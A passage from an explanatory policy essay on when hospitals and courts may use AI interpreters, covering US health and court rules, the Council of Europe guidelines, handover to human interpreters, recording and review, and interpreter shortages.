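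The review requirement is also hard to apply to conversation. It refers to "source documents or materials," and a translator can check a leaflet before the hospital hands it out. But a person who checked every spoken translation before the patient heard it would be doing most of an interpreter's work. *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services* (Nguyen, 2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the federal framework neither clearly includes nor clearly excludes AI, but argues that AI can't replace a qualified person where patients need meaningful access.

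A hospital would still have to offer a qualified interpreter even if its AI interpreter fell outside the definition of machine translation. It could argue that the software is itself a qualified interpreter, since the definition of that term doesn't include the word "human," but it would be hard to show that a model adheres to a code of ethics or preserves a speaker's emotional level. A California bill, AB 1242, would settle the question in that state by excluding AI without human review from the definition of a qualified interpreter. The bill was pending in the state Senate when Nguyen wrote in May.

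A patient could still turn down the human interpreter and choose the software. To make an informed choice, she has to understand the offer, and an AI interpreter might mistranslate it. The rule addresses this problem for patients who want an accompanying adult, such as a relative, to interpret by requiring them to ask in private, with a qualified interpreter present. It has no similar requirement for software, but a hospital could have a professional translate the offer in advance and show or play it in the patient's language.

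### Emergencies, and the status of the rule

Hospitals may temporarily use an unqualified adult or a child to interpret if someone faces an imminent threat and no qualified interpreter is immediately available. When the qualified interpreter arrives, they must confirm or supplement what the first person passed on.

*Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter from the Department of Health and Human Services, takes a similar approach to software. An ambulance crew with no other language help may reasonably use machine translation while it looks for an interpreter, but a qualified translator must check the translation as soon as practicable. The letter isn't legally binding. A translator can check a spoken exchange only if somebody kept a record of it, which the letter doesn't mention.

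The rule has survived recent changes in federal policy. In October 2025, a court struck down only the parts of the 2024 regulations on gender identity, and HHS announced in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against national-origin discrimination. The interpreter requirement was still in the regulations on July 20. An executive order of March 2025 revoked the federal government's older language access policy. According to the National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law*, that order applies to federal agencies and does not change hospitals' duties.

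Enforcement is less certain. On July 23, HHS stopped treating unequal effects as a violation of Title VI, an older civil rights law that also covers organizations with federal funding, and will now pursue only intentional discrimination under that law. Private plaintiffs already had to prove intent, as the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Language-Access Requirements for Federally Funded Programs and Federal Agencies* explains. A hospital that buys a poor AI interpreter to save money probably doesn't intend to discriminate, so patients now depend more on Section 1557.

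HHS still enforces duties to communicate with patients. In April, it resolved two complaints about deaf patients (HHS, 2026), and in September it reached an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over the care of another deaf patient (HHS, 2026). But a hospital can't tell from these cases how the department would treat an AI interpreter that mistranslated Vietnamese.

### Telling people that a machine is interpreting

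In 2024, HHS considered requiring hospitals to notify patients about machine translation but decided against it, according to Nguyen. In a letter later that year, HHS advised warning patients that a translated document may contain errors if no human has checked it. Texas, however, requires disclosure when AI is used in health care services or treatment, and California requires a disclaimer on AI communications that no person has reviewed.

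The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. EU Directive 2010/64 gives suspects and defendants a right to interpretation in criminal proceedings.

Disclosure has limited value in a live conversation. A patient who hears "This translation may contain mistakes" can't tell which sentence is wrong. The warning is useful mainly if she can act on it, such as by asking for a human interpreter.

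### What courts may do

Guidance for American courts is stricter than the health rule. *Machine Translation* (Spulak, 2025), written for the National Center for State Courts, advises courts never to use machine translation in a courtroom, or to convey legal or procedural information anywhere else. Staff may use it for brief exchanges, such as telling a visitor where the bathroom is, referring someone to another service or finding out roughly what a person needs.

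Even directions can have legal consequences. A wrong answer to "Where can I file this?" could make someone miss a deadline. At one court, a pilot translation system kept translating "court" as a place to play sports. Staff didn't speak the language, so they couldn't work out why visitors were confused.

Few courts had much experience with machine translation when Spulak wrote. Of 11 state language access managers who answered a survey, only one reported any use of it, for English captions. Spulak's evidence on accuracy also comes partly from a 2021 study of Google Translate, so the case for an absolute ban needs regular testing against current systems, as Spulak recommends.

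Ohio's Supreme Court proposed turning similar advice into a rule. In 2025 the state had about 250 certified court interpreters, but only four for Haitian Creole, none of whom lived in Ohio, according to WVXU's *Ohio Supreme Court weighs proposed changes to interpreter services, could allow AI* (2025). The proposal would allow AI for basic interpreting but not for proceedings where a person's rights were at stake. It would also allow AI for general information, including court websites and chatbots, the American Translators Association reported.

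The final version of Ohio's court interpreter rules took effect on November 13, 2025. It bars AI from interpreting legal proceedings and from translating substantive legal text, according to Court News Ohio's *Supreme Court Adopts Changes to Court Interpreter Rules*. Courts may use AI for signs and other non-legal text if they disclose it and, when possible, have a human review it. In WYSO's *Amid shortages, Ohio Supreme Court amends requirements for court interpreters* (2025), a court official explained the restrictions by saying that a device might turn the theft of a toolbox into the theft of a dump truck.

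At the same time, Ohio lowered the passing score for provisional interpreters, whom courts use when no certified interpreter is available, from 65% to 55%. NAJIT (2025), an association of court interpreters and translators, had objected that another of the proposed changes would exempt some interpreters from tests that existed in their languages. Ohio's courts can now use a person who scored 55% but not a machine, however well it performs. That may be the right choice, since a person can ask questions and testify about what was said. But it assumes that a weak human interpreter is safer than a machine, which a court could test by giving both the same recordings to interpret.

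The Council of Europe's guidelines of June 2026 don't ban AI interpreters. Under Guideline 14, courts should use them openly, with human oversight and a way to verify or correct the output, and CEPEJ advises particular caution with spoken exchanges. Guideline 10 makes the judge and lawyers responsible for clearing up ambiguity on the record, so a court would have to stop an AI interpreter from guessing what an ambiguous statement means. Guideline 15 recommends documenting the technology and periodically reviewing how well it works.

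Guideline 4 covers cases where no qualified interpreter is available in a reasonable time. CEPEJ suggests searching more widely before lowering standards. In one of its examples, a court in Vienna can't find a Somali interpreter and appoints one in Berlin by video. In another, a court needs a Tigré interpreter, finds none at home or abroad, and appoints a bilingual member of the community. The judge checks that person's independence, keeps the questions short, records the hearing where the law permits and notes the reasons in the file.

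In relay interpreting, one interpreter translates into a widely spoken language and a second translates from that language into the one the listener needs. CEPEJ treats this as a last resort because each step can add errors. An AI interpreter that translates Kyrgyz into German by way of English carries the same risk, and the court may not know that it goes through English.

### Sorting conversations and handing over

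A deployer has to turn these rules into instructions that a receptionist or nurse can follow. The table shows one possible scheme, based on the health rule, HHS's letter and Spulak's advice. In a hospital, the offer of a qualified interpreter applies to every row.

| Conversation | Who interprets | When to hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Directions or opening hours | AI interpreter | The person asks about their own case or symptoms |
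| First questions in an emergency | AI interpreter, if no qualified person is immediately available | A qualified interpreter connects |
| Diagnosis, medication, consent or discharge | Qualified interpreter | |
| Testimony, a plea or legal advice | Qualified interpreter | |

A simple exchange can quickly become complex. If a visitor asks a court clerk where the elevator is and then adds, "I can't come on Tuesday. What happens if I don't?", the clerk should stop and call an interpreter. Spulak warns that this happens often and wants courts to write down what counts as complex, because busy staff who seem to be managing well may not notice the change.

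Deployers should also hand over to a human when either person asks, when someone repeatedly seems confused, or when the software refuses a sentence or stops working. In the Kansas traffic stop, a rule to stop after the second sign of confusion would probably have ended the use of Google Translate before the search. Guidance from the SAFE-AI Task Force, which writes standards for AI in interpreting, calls for a way to switch from AI to a human at any time, and for people to be able to decline the software, confident that a human will come promptly.

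When a human interpreter takes over from an AI interpreter, hospitals should have them confirm what the AI has already passed on. The health rule already requires this when an interpreter replaces a relative. If the AI wrongly told an emergency nurse that a patient takes no blood thinners, the treatment could be dangerous even if everything afterwards is interpreted perfectly. Repeating the questions about medicines, allergies and when the symptoms began takes a minute or two.

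### Recording and review

CEPEJ recommends that recordings used for quality checks capture both the original speech and the rendition, since a reviewer can't detect a mishearing from text alone. The deployer should keep the audio from both people, every rendition, the time, and the version of the system and its instructions. Without the instructions, a reviewer can't tell whether the model softened a complaint by itself or because the deployer had asked for courtesy.

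Google and Zoom promise not to store the speech they translate, which protects patients but leaves nothing to review unless the hospital makes its own recording. SAFE-AI wants people to be able to refuse storage without penalty. A hospital could allow for both review and refusal by recording machine-translated conversations and providing a human interpreter to anyone who doesn't want to be recorded.

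Reviewers need to know both languages and shouldn't answer to the manager who bought the system. They could start with complaints, but people rarely complain about errors they never noticed, so reviewers also need a random sample:

chance of finding at least one faulty conversation = 1 − (1 − share that are faulty)ⁿ

Here n is the number of conversations reviewed. If 2% of conversations contain a serious error and reviewers recognize every one, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 50 and a 95% chance in a sample of 150. Suppose a hospital has 8,000 Spanish conversations a year and 30 Somali ones. A random sample of 150 from the whole would include, on average, fewer than one in Somali, so the hospital should sample each language separately, and it could review all 30 Somali conversations.

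Bilingual employees may catch errors sooner. A Spanish-speaking porter who hears the wrong dose should be able to interrupt, and afterward report the time and room so a reviewer can find the recording. But the hospital shouldn't ask the porter to take over, because the health rule restricts which staff may communicate with patients in another language, and HHS warns in its letter that an employee's own claim to be fluent isn't enough. CEPEJ recommends using complaint procedures to find recurring problems, not to blame individuals, which should make it easier for employees to speak up. Spulak says courts also need to decide who rules on a complaint, what evidence counts and what the person can get if it succeeds.

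CEPEJ and Spulak recommend these safeguards but don't report testing any of them. The 2012 American emergency department study supports requiring qualified interpreters, because well-trained interpreters' errors were much less likely to have potential consequences. The Australian trial that continued after a second interpreter's review shows that later checks can save a case. Neither shows that a nurse will recognize when to hand over to a human interpreter. A hospital could test this by having actors bring up consent or chest pain partway through routine conversations and timing how long staff take to call one.

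### When the alternative is no interpreter

The best argument against strict rules is that banning machine interpreting doesn't make more human interpreters available. About 28.5 million people in the United States had limited English in 2024, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026). Demand for interpreters in Ohio's courts has tripled since 2014, while the number on the state's roster has fallen. *Court Interpreter Shortages Leave Defendants Waiting for Justice* (Austin, 2026) reports that Cook County, which includes Chicago, has fewer than 30 full-time court interpreters. Funding cuts have also led some clinics to drop interpreters, according to *Medical interpreter services in limbo amid federal pressures* (Becker's Hospital Review).

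The delay harms patients and defendants. If the hospital has no interpreter, a daughter may have to tell her mother about a cancer diagnosis. A defendant may spend extra days in jail. Staff who can't use an approved system may also use their own phones to translate, and there may be no record of what was said.

Software can sometimes be a better choice than the only available interpreter. In a small language community, the interpreter may know the patient's husband, and a woman who wants to report abuse might prefer a machine. HHS's letter advises hospitals to find another interpreter if the interpreter and patient know each other, but for a rare language there may be nobody else nearby.

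In a CSA Research survey presented by the Interpreting SAFE-AI Task Force, respondents agreed in 44% of 2,256 answers that a machine interpreter is better than none. They said in only 1% of answers to another question that automated interpreting already matches qualified humans in complex conversations. These opinions don't establish that patients do better with a machine than with a relative or a short wait for a human interpreter.

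A shortage of interpreters justifies using AI only in limited cases, because a hospital with no interpreter in the building may still be able to reach one by phone. If that takes ten minutes, the hospital should compare the AI interpreter with a ten-minute wait, not with a whole consultation without help. Staff can wait that long to get consent for a planned operation, but not to ask the first questions about chest pain.

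The shortage is also worst in languages where software has often been weakest. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026) reports that most organizations it heard from thought Spanish speakers were well served, while speakers of less common languages had trouble getting interpreters. A Somali speaker therefore needs an AI interpreter more than a Spanish speaker does, but also has more reason to distrust it.

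Rules can allow for interpreter shortages while still calling for human interpreters. Hospitals could use tested software until a qualified interpreter is available, record the exchange, and postpone any decision that can safely wait. They should also log each patient's language and how long the patient waited. If temporary software use regularly lasts the whole appointment for patients who speak a particular language, the hospital needs more interpreters for that language.

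Courts should be stricter about testimony and pleas, but Spulak's ban on using machine translation for any procedural information goes too far when a defendant would otherwise be told nothing. A detained defendant whose hearing is postponed for lack of an interpreter needs to know why he is going back to his cell and when he will return to court. Courts can have professionals translate that message in advance, leaving a space for the date in digits. If the message hasn't been translated into his language, a recorded machine translation is better than nothing, as long as an interpreter repeats the message as soon as the court finds one and nobody asks him to agree to anything in the meantime.
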